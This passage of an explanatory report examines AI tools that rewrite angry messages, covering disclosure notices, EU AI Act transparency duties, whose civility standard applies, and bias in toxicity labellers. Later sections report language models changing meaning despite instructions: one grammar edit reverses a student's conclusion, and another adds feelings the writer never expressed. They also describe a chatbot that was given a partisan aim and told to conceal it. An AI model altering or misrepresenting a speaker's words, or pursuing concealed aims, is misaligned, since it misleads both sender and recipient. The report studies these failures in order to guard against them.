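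People who knew the intent argued back more in their heads. They found the chatbot more manipulative, felt about 5 points colder towards it on a 100-point scale, and supported stronger penalties for the campaign that used it. They did not become noticeably angrier. The estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 issues. However, the card revealed the aim, the method and the order to conceal the aim together, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't tell which mattered most.

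For a rewriting tool, this suggests that "AI helped with this message" is a weaker notice than "this app suggests calmer wording so that people keep talking", which gives recipients something to judge the message by. But the experiment studied chatbots, not messages that a person wrote and a tool reworded, and the difference matters in two ways.

People who are writing to another person don't expect AI, so even a bare label would be news to them. The label might also weaken kind words more than arguments, because an argument's quality doesn't depend on who wrote it, while a compliment such as the one in rewrite B is worth little unless the speaker means it. According to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, Gallegos and colleagues (2026) found that labelling written arguments as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, and Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that dialogue persuaded people about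 equally well whether they thought their partner was an AI or a human.

Second, the chatbot's goal was partisan and secret. "To keep this conversation calm" sounds much less threatening than "to change your opinion", so disclosing the calming goal may have less of a downside for an operator. This is a guess, but an operator can test it on its own users before choosing a notice.

The stated goal also has to be true. A company that softens messages to keep people on its platform longer should not say it wants to help them understand each other. Recipients can't check such statements, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that disclosures of purpose should be binding and open to audit.

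### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, sets out the main duties to disclose AI. Some apply to providers, which develop an AI system and offer it or put it to use under their own name, and others to deployers, which use one professionally. The operator of a rewriting tool can be both.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission reads the article. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The European Commission (2026) approved the text on 20 July but put off formal adoption until the translations were ready. The web page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated in November, now has them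 in most EU languages.

Article 50(1) requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI, such as a chatbot. It rarely helps the recipient of a rewritten message, because the guidelines exclude cases in which a person passes on the AI's output, such as when customer service staff use AI to help them write to customers.

#### Does a change of tone count as editing?

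Article 50(2) is more relevant. It requires providers of systems that generate or manipulate text to mark the output in a form that software can read, and to provide a way to detect the mark. It exempts AI that assists with standard editing, AI that does not substantially alter the input or its meaning, and systems that the law authorises for fighting crime.

In section 4 of the guidelines, the European Commission describes standard editing as preparing existing content for publication or distribution, for example by making small improvements to grammar, readability and format. Editing is no longer standard if it materially changes the content in ways that affect "its meaning, style or intent". The same three features help to decide whether an alteration is substantial, which must be judged case by case.

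The guidelines don't mention tone in this passage, and their examples are somewhat ambiguous. Minor stylistic polishing needs no mark if it leaves the substance, meaning, style and messaging alone. Rewriting needs a mark if it "changes style, structure and meaning" beyond minor correction. An operator could argue from that example that a change of style needs no mark unless the meaning changes too, even though a material change of style is enough to go beyond standard editing under the general definition.

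B clearly needs a mark under either reading, because so little of the original meaning survives.

A is a closer case, but it probably needs a mark too, because it weakens the demand and removes most of the contempt, which affects both style and intent. An operator might still call it polishing, since it keeps the accusation and the speaker's side. Roblox's change from "Hurry tf up!" to "Hurry up!" looks much more like minor polishing. In general, the operator of a tool meant to change the tone of angry messages should not rely on the editing exception.

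#### Why the recipient still sees nothing

Article 50(2) requires providers to apply a mark that software can read. They may add a visible label but don't have to, and without one a recipient would need to suspect that AI was used and run a detector.

Short messages may not carry even an invisible mark. Companies can voluntarily sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* to show that they comply. According to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), the code's final version requires a watermark only in free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. A and B have fewer than 20 words each, so a signatory's tool could produce B and send it without any mark, even though B falls outside both editing exceptions.

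As Freshfields explains, the first draft of the code would have required deployers to sort deepfakes and published text into "fully AI-generated" and "AI-assisted". The final code, published on 10 June 2026, dropped that requirement, though deployers can still choose between optional icons for generated and modified content. The distinction would have been little help to recipients of softened messages, since A and B are both AI-assisted.

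#### Public posts and phone calls

Article 50(4) covers visible labels. It requires deployers to disclose when AI has generated or manipulated a text that they publish to inform the public on a matter of public interest. Politics counts as a matter of public interest, and informing the public includes communicating opinions. But the European Commission treats a text as published only if a fairly large and open-ended set of people can read it, which excludes private correspondence and small closed groups.

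Ordinary users are also exempt when they use AI for purely personal purposes. Someone who softens the example message with an assistant and posts it on a public forum doesn't have to label it. But a forum that automatically rewrote its members' political posts would be using the AI under its own authority, so it could well count as the deployer and have to label each rewritten post.

A deployer need not label a text that has had human review or editorial control if someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The review has to cover the substance, not just the grammar. The exception no longer applies if AI makes substantive changes after the review. If a charity's director approved a statement on gun laws and an AI tool then softened its demands, the charity would have to label the result.

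Article 50(3) requires deployers of systems that infer emotions from biometric data to inform the people exposed to them. A European call centre whose voice-softening software detects anger in a customer's voice might therefore have to tell callers about it, though no similar rule covers a filter that looks for anger in their emails.

#### Dates and penalties

The transition period has just ended. Systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply with the marking and detection rules in Article 50(2), while the other duties applied from August. Messages that a tool rewrote before 2 August don't need marks. According to Freshfields, signatories of the code have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work with one another.

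Breaches can cost up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. Signing the code is voluntary, but *EU AI Act Update*, a summary by another law firm, Stephenson Harwood, warns that companies that don't sign may face closer scrutiny.

### Four kinds of notice

Since the law mostly leaves private messages alone, an operator can choose when to tell recipients and how much. It can do so when they join, at the start of a conversation or on each changed message, and it can let them open the original. The invented example helps to compare these options. Suppose a recipient trusts the notice, remembers it and reads a polite message:

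| Notice | What the recipient knows | Chance they should give that the writer is respectful |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing about the tool | 56%, but they believe 80% |
| On joining | Tools may soften messages on this platform | 56% for everyone, if everyone uses the tool |
| Per conversation | This person has the tool on | 56% for people with the tool, 80% for people without it |
| Per message | The tool changed this message | 20% if the message has a mark, 80% if not |
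| Original on request | What the speaker first wrote | Depends on what the original says |

**A notice on joining** takes the least effort to provide, but it is also the easiest for recipients to forget. It doesn't reach recipients who never joined, such as a parent who gets ordinary texts from someone using an app. In its advice on chatbots, the European Commission rejects notices that appear only in terms and conditions, as well as vague ones such as "Services on this website use AI". Neither rule covers a person's messages rewritten by AI, but an operator would do well to follow both.

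**A notice for each conversation** reaches the recipient when they need it and is specific to one person. But it casts the same doubt on every polite message, including those the speaker wrote alone. Long conversations also need reminders. For chatbots, the European Commission considers one prominent notice enough in most cases, but recommends more where people may be distressed or are more likely to be misled, as in complaint handling.

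**A notice on each message** restores most of the information that the tool removed. In the example, it lets the recipient tell every softened message from one that was polite to begin with. But it also reveals that the speaker's draft was rude, and a recipient who understood this would trust a marked message no more than an insult. Few speakers would accept help on those terms, and anyone could avoid the mark by pasting in a rewrite from another AI.

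The mark's usefulness also depends on which changes trigger it. A tool that suggests improvements to everything might also reword two in three of the polite drafts, and then 100 marked messages would come from respectful people and 100 from hostile ones. Recipients could then learn nothing about the writer from the mark. People also stop noticing marks that appear everywhere. An operator should therefore mark changes to the claim, side, strength, demand or attitude, but not spelling corrections.

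**Showing the original on request** is the most informative option, but only for recipients who open it. Whether it is fair depends on what the speaker did. The recipient has no claim to a draft the speaker never sent. When a filter rewrites incoming messages, though, the speaker did send the original. With automatic rewriting, the speaker pressed "Send" on the original but may have relied on the tool to keep it from being read, so the operator has to explain beforehand who can open it.

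Words work better than a symbol alone. Freshfields reports that in user tests of the EU icons in several countries, people noticed and understood the icons significantly better when they included an explicit text label such as "modified".

The notice should describe what the app changed as well as the technology it used. "AI-generated" would be wrong for A, because the accusation and the demand came from a human. "The app softened the tone" is accurate for A but would mislead a reader of B. An honest notice for B would have to read something like "The app left out a demand and added a compliment".

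### Which notice to use

The recommendations below depend on the design and the stakes. The stakes are low when strangers talk once, as in a game or a debate about gun laws. The stakes are high when the recipient may rely on the message to make a decision that is hard to undo, as in arrangements between separated parents, disputes at work and negotiations over money.

| Design | Low stakes | High stakes |
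|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing assistant | A notice on joining that names the goal | A notice in each conversation, with reminders |
| Automatic rewriting | A notice on each changed message | The same, plus the original on request; no automatic changes to the claim, side or demand |
| Incoming filter | A notice on each changed message, plus the original on request | The same, with a description of what the filter removed |

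With a rephrasing assistant, the speaker has read the words and chosen to send them, so the recipient mainly needs to know that such help exists. Marking each rephrased message would reveal that the speaker had first written something else. For separated parents, the notice could read: "Both of you can use an assistant that suggests calmer wording. The sender decides what to send." Because the notice applies to both parents, neither learns whether the other used the assistant on a particular day, which matters for a parent who softens messages to avoid provoking an abusive former partner. If the notice could put someone at risk, the operator should let them turn it off.

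Because drafts are kept private, a recipient who gets B from a rephrasing assistant will know only that the compliment might have come from an app. A conversation notice makes the recipient less likely to mistake the compliment for the speaker's own, but can't rule that out. The tool should therefore offer only compliments that the speaker's draft gives some reason to believe.

Automatic rewriting needs a notice on each changed message because nobody chose the new words. Roblox already tells everyone in the chat when its filter has changed a message, which is enough when the change is to a swear word. A platform can't offer to show an original that its rules forbid, but it can describe the kind of change. When the stakes are high, a notice doesn't make up for a demand that the rewrite left out, because the recipient may act before opening the original.

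A person who has switched on an incoming filter knows that it exists and why, but not which messages it has changed or whether it left out anything they need. A line such as "Hidden: one insult and one complaint about lateness" lets them decide whether to look without making them read the insult. They can't make that decision if the message is blurred or shortened with no description.

Operators should also test whether recipients who get a notice judge the speaker's wishes and feelings more accurately than those who don't. Asking whether people remember the notice is not enough, because nearly everyone in the UK experiment remembered the AI label and it changed nothing. If the notice doesn't improve accuracy, the operator needs a different notice or a tool that changes the speaker's words less.

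## Choosing whose idea of civility the tool applies

Every tool that softens messages applies some standard of civility. People disagree about what civility requires, and a standard that seems neutral to the operator can burden some speakers more than others. Often nobody chose the standard, because it came with a prompt or toxicity classifier that the operator adopted for other reasons. Operators should write the standard down, let the people it affects decide as much of it as possible, and check that the tool treats equally hostile messages alike, whichever group wrote them.

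### Politeness, respect and receptiveness

In *Democracy online*, Papacharissi (2004) distinguishes politeness, a matter of etiquette, from civility, which she defines as respect for the collective traditions of democracy. For her study, two coders read 268 messages from political newsgroups, an early kind of online forum. They called a message impolite if it contained things like name-calling, vulgarity, sarcasm or shouting in capitals. They called it uncivil if it threatened democracy, threatened other people's rights or stereotyped a group.

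The coders found 59 impolite messages and 38 uncivil ones, but only 17 were both. A tool that looked only for impoliteness would have stepped in on 42 messages that were impolite but not uncivil, and missed 21 of the 38 uncivil ones.

Politeness can also hide what people think. Papacharissi cites research in which polite speakers hedged their opinions, offered token agreement and asserted common ground. Rewrite B also hedges and asserts common ground. Papacharissi quotes the sociologist Erving Goffman, who warned that a very considerate person leaves others feeling that they "do not know how they really stand" with that person.

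Respecting an opponent's standing involves something different. The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, whose work is the source of the term democratic reciprocity, describe what it requires in *What Deliberative Democracy Means*. Citizens owe each other reasons that the others can understand and could accept, and they should judge an opponent's position on its merits before explaining it by bad motives. The example message goes straight to motives. Gutmann and Thompson don't rule out such accusations altogether. Respect may even require critics to point out a position's defective origins, but they must show that the defect exists.

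This standard allows moral conflict. In *The purpose of deliberative democracy, part 4*, the same two authors ask citizens to justify their views in ways that reject as little as possible of the other side's position. They also warn that leaving out moral argument makes unjustifiable compromises more common. B's proposal to look at gun safety together contains no moral argument.

The political theorist Teresa Bejan defends a much less demanding standard in *Mere Civility* (The Immanent Frame, 2017). She takes it from Roger Williams, who founded Rhode Island in the seventeenth century and despised most other people's religious beliefs. Williams thought people who felt contempt for each other could still live together and keep arguing if they tolerated one another's incivility. Messina (2022) objects that this standard requires too little of speakers, who normally have reason to limit themselves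 to speech that engages rationally with what others have said. An operator who followed Bejan would leave most angry messages alone, while one who followed Messina would have more reason to offer help.

Receptiveness means using language to show a willingness to engage thoughtfully with opposing views. In *Conversational receptiveness*, Yeomans, Minson and colleagues (2020) developed an algorithm that measures it in text. *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict*, a follow-up, gives the weights of an updated version. Agreement (0.263) and acknowledgement (0.255) raise the score by far the most. Negations such as "would not" lower it the most (−0.071), and words that introduce reasons, such as "because", lower it very slightly (−0.004).

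These weights reflect what readers experience as engagement, which often differs from what speakers expect. The measure is therefore useful for keeping a conversation going, but less suitable as a general standard of civility, because it penalizes the word "not", which people need when they have to refuse a request.

| Standard | Example message | Rewrite A | Rewrite B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | Fails | Mostly passes | Passes |
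| Respect for standing | Fails: gives the whole other camp a shameful motive | Still fails: gives gun owners the same motive | Appears to pass |
| Receptiveness | Low | A little higher, thanks to "I think" | High |

B does best on all three, even though it leaves out the speaker's side and demand. So no civility standard is enough by itself, and the operator needs a separate rule about fidelity. A speaker who wanted to show more respect while keeping the demand could write: "Children are dying, and I can't see how owning a gun matters more than that. I want guns banned." This version drops the accusation about motives, so a tool should offer it only as a suggestion.

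The gun-control assistant's techniques reflect different standards of civility. Making a message politer follows etiquette, affirming that the partner may hold a different view respects their standing, and restating their point shows receptiveness. Argyle and colleagues were concerned about goals that overemphasise civility, which is partly why they measured whether people felt understood. Users still accepted the politer versions most often. Favouring politeness may be a general habit, since slides from the Harvard Kennedy School on follow-up research report that people told to sound more receptive become polite and formal instead of engaging.

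### The case against calming people down

Anger can be informative. The recipient of the example message learns that the speaker regards gun deaths as an outrage and blames the other camp, whereas a mild version can make the same deaths sound routine. A post on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association, 2024) argues that incivility gives people an outlet for righteous anger and a way to stand with victims and resist injustice. It also argues that civility eases friction and helps people cooperate, and that a diverse society needs both.

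A demand for calm can also draw attention away from the grievance. In *Letter from Birmingham Jail*, King (1963) told white clergymen who had criticised the civil rights demonstrations in Birmingham, Alabama, that they deplored the demonstrations but showed no similar concern for the conditions that had caused them. He argued that the purpose of nonviolent direct action was to create enough tension to make a community that had refused to negotiate confront the issue. A tool that measured success by how little tension a conversation contained would have rated his campaign a failure.

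Tone policing means responding to a complaint by objecting to how the person expressed it. Critics argue that it affects people with a grievance most, because they have the most reason to be angry and often the least power to decide whose anger is acceptable. The political theorist Linda Zerilli makes a feminist version of this argument in *Against Civility* (2014), noting that women who spoke in public for their own rights were called uncivil.

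People may also judge the same emotion differently depending on who shows it. Santa Clara University's *Civic Virtue versus Servile Civility* cites a Trump administration spokesperson who praised the "righteous anger" of Brett Kavanaugh, then a US Supreme Court nominee, and contrasted it with the "shrieking hysteria" of women protesters. The 2002 conference paper *Legitimizing Public Discourse* argues that calls for civility can silence opposition even when nobody intends it.

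One of Bejan's historical examples resembles a modern word filter. Maryland's Toleration Act of 1649 banned seventeen offensive names for religious groups, including "Puritan" and "popish priest". The law was meant to protect tolerance, but in practice prosecuting incivility was hard to distinguish from persecution, as English Catholics and Quakers discovered.

Automatic rewriting software makes the problem worse because it changes a complaint's tone before the recipient reads it, so the sender and recipient may both fail to notice. When a person responds to a complaint by criticising its tone, the sender can point out that this changes the subject.

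### What a civil tone can do

However, hostility silences people too. Argyle and colleagues cite studies linking hostile political talk to withdrawal from politics and public life. Papacharissi, who defends heated argument, reports that insults in a newsgroup about India often deterred people from joining in. An operator who protects every angry speaker will lose some of these people, who may have grievances of their own.

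A civil tone can also carry a radical demand, and King's letter is a good example. King addresses it to "My dear Fellow Clergymen". 

In "Letter from Birmingham Jail", King stays courteous throughout, yet he defends breaking unjust laws and names white moderates as a main obstacle to equal rights. He created tension through his demands and actions and did not need insults to do it.

Courteous speakers might worry that opponents will take advantage of them. The follow-up study on receptiveness, which had 17,184 participants in total, tested this and other worries. When the researchers trained one person to write receptively, that person's political opponent became more receptive too. Yeomans and colleagues had already found that Wikipedia editors who wrote more receptive posts received fewer personal attacks from editors who disagreed with them, although this is only a correlation.

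This evidence supports offering people help with their tone much more than it supports imposing a tone on them. King chose his own words, and his courtesy did not weaken his demand. An operator can respect both sides of the argument by applying the standard to threats, slurs and personal insults, and not treating anger, blame or blunt demands as faults in themselves.

### How a standard enters a tool unnoticed

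A few lines in a prompt can settle what counts as civil. Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026), in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, developed a way for a language model to make its own output less toxic. When the model judges that it has written something toxic, a prompt tells it to rewrite the text respectfully while preserving the core meaning. The prompt also tells it to focus on "growth and potential rather than criticism", and gives three examples:

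| Original | What the rewrite tells the reader |
|---|---|
| "These students are lazy and don't want to work" | They "may benefit from additional motivation and support" |
| "He is weak and can't handle anything" | He "is working on building his resilience" |
| "That idea is dumb and won't work" | It "might need some refinement to be more effective" |

A milder word than "lazy" would be enough to remove the insult from the first sentence. The rewrite also shifts responsibility from the students to whoever ought to support them, which takes a side in a debate about education. A teacher who believes the students are refusing to work would seem to be asking for more resources. In the last example, "won't work" isn't an insult, but the rewrite makes someone who warned that a plan would fail appear to think it is nearly ready.

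Zhang and colleagues wrote this prompt for text that a model produces, and they tested the method on material full of stereotypes about minorities, where little of the original is worth keeping. The same instructions become a problem if someone applies them to what people write. They would push the example message towards B, because its accusation is criticism and has nothing to do with growth or potential.

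Training can also pass a prompt's standard of civility to a model that never receives the prompt. Zhang and colleagues saved each toxic sentence with its rewrite and trained models to prefer the rewrite. An operator who built a softening tool on such a model could end up with one that favors encouragement over criticism, without ever seeing the instruction behind that preference.

Their method also has each model list words that tend to signal toxicity in its own writing. For two of the four models, the five most common include "not", which came from phrases such as "are not capable of being civilized". This does little harm in the original setting, because a listed word only triggers a closer check. In a tool for people's messages, the list would single out refusals for extra scrutiny.

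### Whose messages get flagged

Bias in toxicity labels is an old problem. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap and colleagues found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. Some of the bias came from the human labels used in training, since annotators called fewer of these tweets offensive when the researchers pointed out the dialect. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap and other colleagues found that annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

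Large language models are replacing those classifiers, and they have their own bias. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared models' labels with those of human raters on 1.25 million comments from news sites. Among comments that the raters considered non-toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12 per cent of those without the word "you" and 51 per cent of those that used it four or more times. For a single human rater, the figures were 6 and 10 per cent. Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" instead of "you".

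All seven language models in the study had this bias. Making Haiku flag fewer comments did not remove it, and showing Haiku the comment that someone was replying to made the bias worse. This matters a great deal for rewriting tools because people who write to each other often use "you". Among the non-toxic comments, 23 per cent of those that started a thread addressed someone directly, compared with 61 per cent of those at least six replies down. A tool with this bias would interrupt people who stay to answer their critics more often than people who post once and leave.

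A developer who used such a model to score rewrites could also reward the wrong changes, because replacing "you" with a third-person phrase would improve the score even if the message stayed just as hostile. Rewrite A makes this kind of change by replacing "you people" with "gun owners".

A labeller can agree well with human raters overall and still have such biases. When Yue and Vance had Haiku rate toxicity from 0 to 100, its ratings were closer to the human raters' than those of Google's Gemma model. But Haiku's ratings suggested that toxicity rises as a thread gets deeper, while the raters' and Gemma's suggested a slight fall. An operator who chose a labeller by accuracy alone could pick the one that distorts conversations more.

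These comparisons concern wording and position in a thread, and they don't show whether the bias affects some dialects or political camps more than others. An operator has to test that for its own tool.

A tool's suggestions can favour one culture even if it flags messages fairly. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, had people in India and the United States write with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions drew Indian participants towards Western writing styles and saved them less effort than they saved Americans. The tasks did not involve angry messages, but cultures also differ in how directly they think people should criticise someone. Papacharissi warns that imposing one standard of politeness on groups outside the mainstream may erase what makes them distinctive.

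### Who should set the standard

| Who decides | Where it works best | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Threats, slurs and other content the platform bans anyway | The operator may prefer calm for its own reasons |
| Speaker | Rephrasing assistants | Recipients may still find the message hostile |
| Community vote | Forums with a stable membership | The majority's manners bind everyone |
| Both parties | Separated parents, colleagues, long negotiations | One person may pressure the other or refuse everything |

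Operators have to set some rules because they are responsible for what happens on their platforms. But Bejan describes how a wider version of this power leads to what she calls civil silence. This was the ideal of Thomas Hobbes, who wanted the sovereign to regulate citizens' speech so that disagreement would cause less offence. A company that rewrites every sharp remark acts on a similar idea, though it has less authority than a sovereign.

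A community vote can be unfair to a minority with different habits, even if it seems more democratic. Suppose 900 members of a forum consider blunt orders rude, and 100 come from a background where such orders are normal. A rule to soften orders would pass easily. It would rarely change the 900's messages but would change the other members' messages every day. The vote should therefore set only a default that speakers can turn off, and the forum should consult the people whose messages would change most before the vote.

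Two people who write to each other regularly can agree on their own standard. Each could tick the kinds of change they accept, such as removing swear words or insults, and the tool would make only the changes both had ticked. Either person could therefore block a change, but that only preserves the sender's own words, and a recipient who faces abuse can still filter incoming messages.

For most tools, it is best to divide the decision. The operator should set a short list of banned content, speakers should choose the style of their outgoing messages, and recipients should choose what their own filters hide. Communities and pairs can add shared defaults, but they shouldn't be able to authorise a change to someone's claim, side or demand.

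### Writing the standard down and testing it

A written standard lets speakers and outside critics find assumptions that the operator has missed. It should be short enough for users to read:

1. Name the kind of civility the tool promotes, whether politeness, respect for standing or receptiveness. "Constructive" is too vague, because it could mean any of them.
2. List what makes the tool step in, with examples that fall just on either side of the line. Include examples from opposing political camps and from the dialects that users write in.
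3. List what is never a reason to step in, such as anger without insult, a refusal, an accusation with reasons or the word "you".
4. Publish the prompt and its worked examples, and name the model that labels messages and the threshold at which it flags them.
5. State who can change the standard and how users can object to it.

The operator should then check whether the tool intervenes equally often when different groups write equally hostile messages. This requires volunteers who agree to share their original messages with researchers and say which groups they belong to. Raters from each group should judge how hostile the messages are without knowing what the tool did. They should see the conversation around each message and be told its dialect, since Sap and colleagues found that knowing the dialect changes people's judgements.

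Comparing the overall rates isn't enough, as an invented example shows. Two groups each write 1,000 messages:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Calm messages | 800 | 900 |
| Tool stepped in | 40 (5%) | 120 (13%) |
| Hostile messages | 200 | 100 |
| Tool stepped in | 160 (80%) | 80 (80%) |
| All interventions | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |

The tool treats hostile messages from both groups alike, but it steps in on calm messages from Group 2 more than two and a half times as often as on calm messages from Group 1. At Group 1's rate, it would have stepped in on 45 of Group 2's 900 calm messages, but it stepped in on 75 more than that. The overall intervention rates are still identical because Group 2 wrote fewer hostile messages.

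The operator also needs enough messages to rule out chance. Here the gap for calm messages is 8.3 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 6 to 11 points. With a tenth as many messages, the interval would run from about 0 to 17 points, too wide to be much use.

If the raters share the tool's bias, they will classify some of Group 2's calm messages as hostile, and this check will show a smaller gap or none. The operator should report each rater group's judgements separately and add a test that relies less on raters. To test for dialect bias, people who speak both varieties can write the same message in each, and the operator can compare how the tool responds. To test for the bias that Yue and Vance found, the operator can replace "you" with "they" and see whether the tool still steps in.

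To test for political bias, the operator can write pairs of messages that mirror each other from opposite sides. An opponent of gun control might answer the example message with "You people care more about banning guns than about women who can't defend themselves. Leave them alone." No two messages are equally hostile in every respect, so the test needs a few hundred pairs on many topics. The operator should count how often the tool softens only one message in a pair and check whether that message usually comes from the same side.

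A tool can avoid bias in its timing by stepping in without judging whether a message is hostile. The gun-control assistant did this by stepping in at fixed turns, and a tool could also wait for the speaker to ask. The suggestions can still be biased, so the operator should also compare how often they weaken or drop each group's demands. The operator should repeat all these checks whenever the model, prompt or threshold changes.

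## Checking that the speaker's meaning survived

A language model can change what a message means even when told not to. The usual automatic check, a similarity score, often misses such changes because a rewrite can reverse a demand while keeping nearly all the words. The most informative test is to show the rewrite to people who haven't seen the original and ask them what the speaker wants. Few operators can do that for every message, so they need quicker checks for everyday use and regular tests with people on a sample of messages to find out what those checks miss.

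### Models change meaning even when told not to

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 participants, chosen at random, a language model to use as they liked, and the other 45 wrote alone. Twenty-seven of the 55 had the model generate much of the essay, and the other 28 wrote most of it themselves. Another model then judged whether each essay answered yes, no or neither.

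The share of neutral essays was 68.9 per cent higher among the heavy users than among people who wrote alone. This is a relative increase, so 30 neutral essays in every 100 would become about 51. The comparison is weaker evidence than a fully randomised one, because participants chose how much to use the model. People with no firm opinion about money may have been more willing to let it write for them.

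Heavy users felt their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as people who wrote alone. An operator that only asks speakers whether they like a rewrite could miss a loss they would report if asked directly.

Editing an existing text is closer to what a softening tool does. To study editing, Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student had revised their draft after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave three models the same drafts and comments, with five instructions: revise generally, make minimal edits, correct the grammar, complete the essay or expand it. The models changed the essays more than the students had, and shifted them in a common direction.

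One grammar correction changed a student's conclusion. The student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars. In the version by Anthropic's Claude Haiku, "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", and America is not ready "until we can implement them efficiently". The edit reverses the student's reason, drops "perhaps" and adds a condition the student never mentioned. The argument is now incoherent because the new reason supports the opposite conclusion.

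Two details make the general result less alarming. The prompt for "minimal" edits told the models to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count, so it did not clearly ask for restraint. The expert comments covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so a model that received them and was told to correct grammar had conflicting instructions. Without the comments, grammar edits moved the essays by only 0.010 to 0.013 on one measure of distance between texts. With them, the figures for two of the models rose to 0.033 and 0.042. An operator should therefore give a rewriting model one narrow task and no advice that might conflict with it.

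More capable models still have the problem. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories in March 2026. In separate prompts, van Nuenen asked each model to improve each story, to simply rewrite it, and to improve it while preserving "the author's voice and emotional tone", which produced 2,700 rewrites. The study tracked 13 features of style, such as contractions, word length and first-person pronouns.

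When asked to improve the stories, all three models moved all 13 features in the same direction, towards more formal and polished prose. The voice-preserving prompt made the changes 32 per cent smaller on average, but 85 per cent of them still went in the same direction. Words such as "because" and "therefore" still became rarer, which matters when a message gives reasons.

According to van Nuenen, prompts are better at stopping models from adding flourishes than at stopping them from removing things, but models can still add things. One writer described feeling pure happiness after cheering up a stranger online. Claude was instructed to preserve the writer's voice, but it added that the feeling was "Not proud, not accomplished", although the writer hadn't mentioned pride.

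### How a rewrite can score well and still lose something

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues report seemingly more reassuring figures in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. They had three older models rewrite thousands of stories, essays, speeches and other texts. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, 87 per cent of the rewrites scored above 0.95. Nature Asia, in the journal's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2026), takes this to mean that the models largely kept the original meaning. But variation in writing complexity, which includes vocabulary variety and sentence structure, fell by 21 to 50 per cent.

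Both results can be true. If a model rewrites one person's short, blunt sentences and another's long, careful ones in the same medium style, each text keeps its subject, but readers can no longer tell the writers apart by style. Sourati and colleagues found that software trained to infer authors' traits, such as age, personality and political party, was about 6 percentage points less accurate after rewriting. With speeches from the US Congress, it more often misclassified Republicans as Democrats. The rewritten speeches may have argued for the same policies, but a recipient who also relies on style could misjudge the speaker's side.

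The similarity scores are also weaker evidence of unchanged meaning than they seem. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

Even unrelated sentences may score well above 0, so a score of 0.95 may be less impressive than it sounds. The post *Why cosine_similarity between embedding vectors is always above .68*, on OpenAI's developer forum, gives an example from the embedding model that Sourati and colleagues used, in which a sentence about a recession and one about tulips scored 0.70.

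The same cosine score can mean different degrees of similarity in other embedding models. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, compared six models' scores with human ratings of how similar two sentences are. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 out of 1 with one model and 0.189 with another. Tacheny recommends converting each model's scores to the human scale, using pairs that people have rated. This makes a threshold meaningful, but it never changes which of two pairs scores higher, so a reversed demand that scored above a faithful rewrite will still do so after the conversion.

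Similarity scores often fail to catch a reversed meaning, because a reversal may change a single word while a faithful rewrite changes most of them. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) gives the example of "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white", which share a topic and almost all their words. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) audited a working system that was supposed to catch rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. It caught none of 56 harmful changes, including one that turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96 for similarity.

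Changing "must" to "should" was among the hardest changes to detect. In one set of texts, every instruction weakened this way scored closer to its original than any faithful rewrite did. That is a serious weakness in a check on a softening tool, whose main job is to make messages less forceful. The sets were small and came from one project, and some embedding models did much better when the reversals and the faithful rewrites shared the same number of words with the original. But no single threshold worked well across different kinds of rewrites.

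The same problem affects the two studies of rewriting, which both used a small embedding model called MiniLM. Van Nuenen found average similarities of 0.84 to 0.90, far above the 0.22 for random pairs of stories, and concluded that the content had survived. Abdulhai and colleagues interpreted movement in the same model's vectors as a change of meaning. Since the vectors mix wording with meaning, they aren't enough on their own to support either conclusion. The reversed conclusion about self-driving cars is better evidence of a change in meaning, although it is only one example.

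### What the topic test can't detect

The gun-control experiment instead checked whether rewording changed the mix of topics. Argyle and colleagues turned the messages into vectors, used software to group similar ones and asked GPT-4 to label the groups. They then compared the mixes before and after rewording with a chi-squared test. For each topic, this test squares the difference between the actual and expected number of messages, then divides the result by the expected number. The sum across topics is 0 if the two mixes are identical.

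The result was 0.150, with N = 871 and p = 1.00, so the mixes were almost identical. This rules out some crude failures, such as a model that turns every message into the same pleasantry.

Comparing totals before and after rewriting can miss individual messages that lose their side, strength or demand, partly because opposite changes cancel out. Suppose 50 of 100 messages call for stricter gun laws and 50 defend gun rights, and rewriting switches the side of 20 messages in each group. The totals stay at 50 and 50, so chi-squared is 0, but 40 people now appear to hold their opponents' view.

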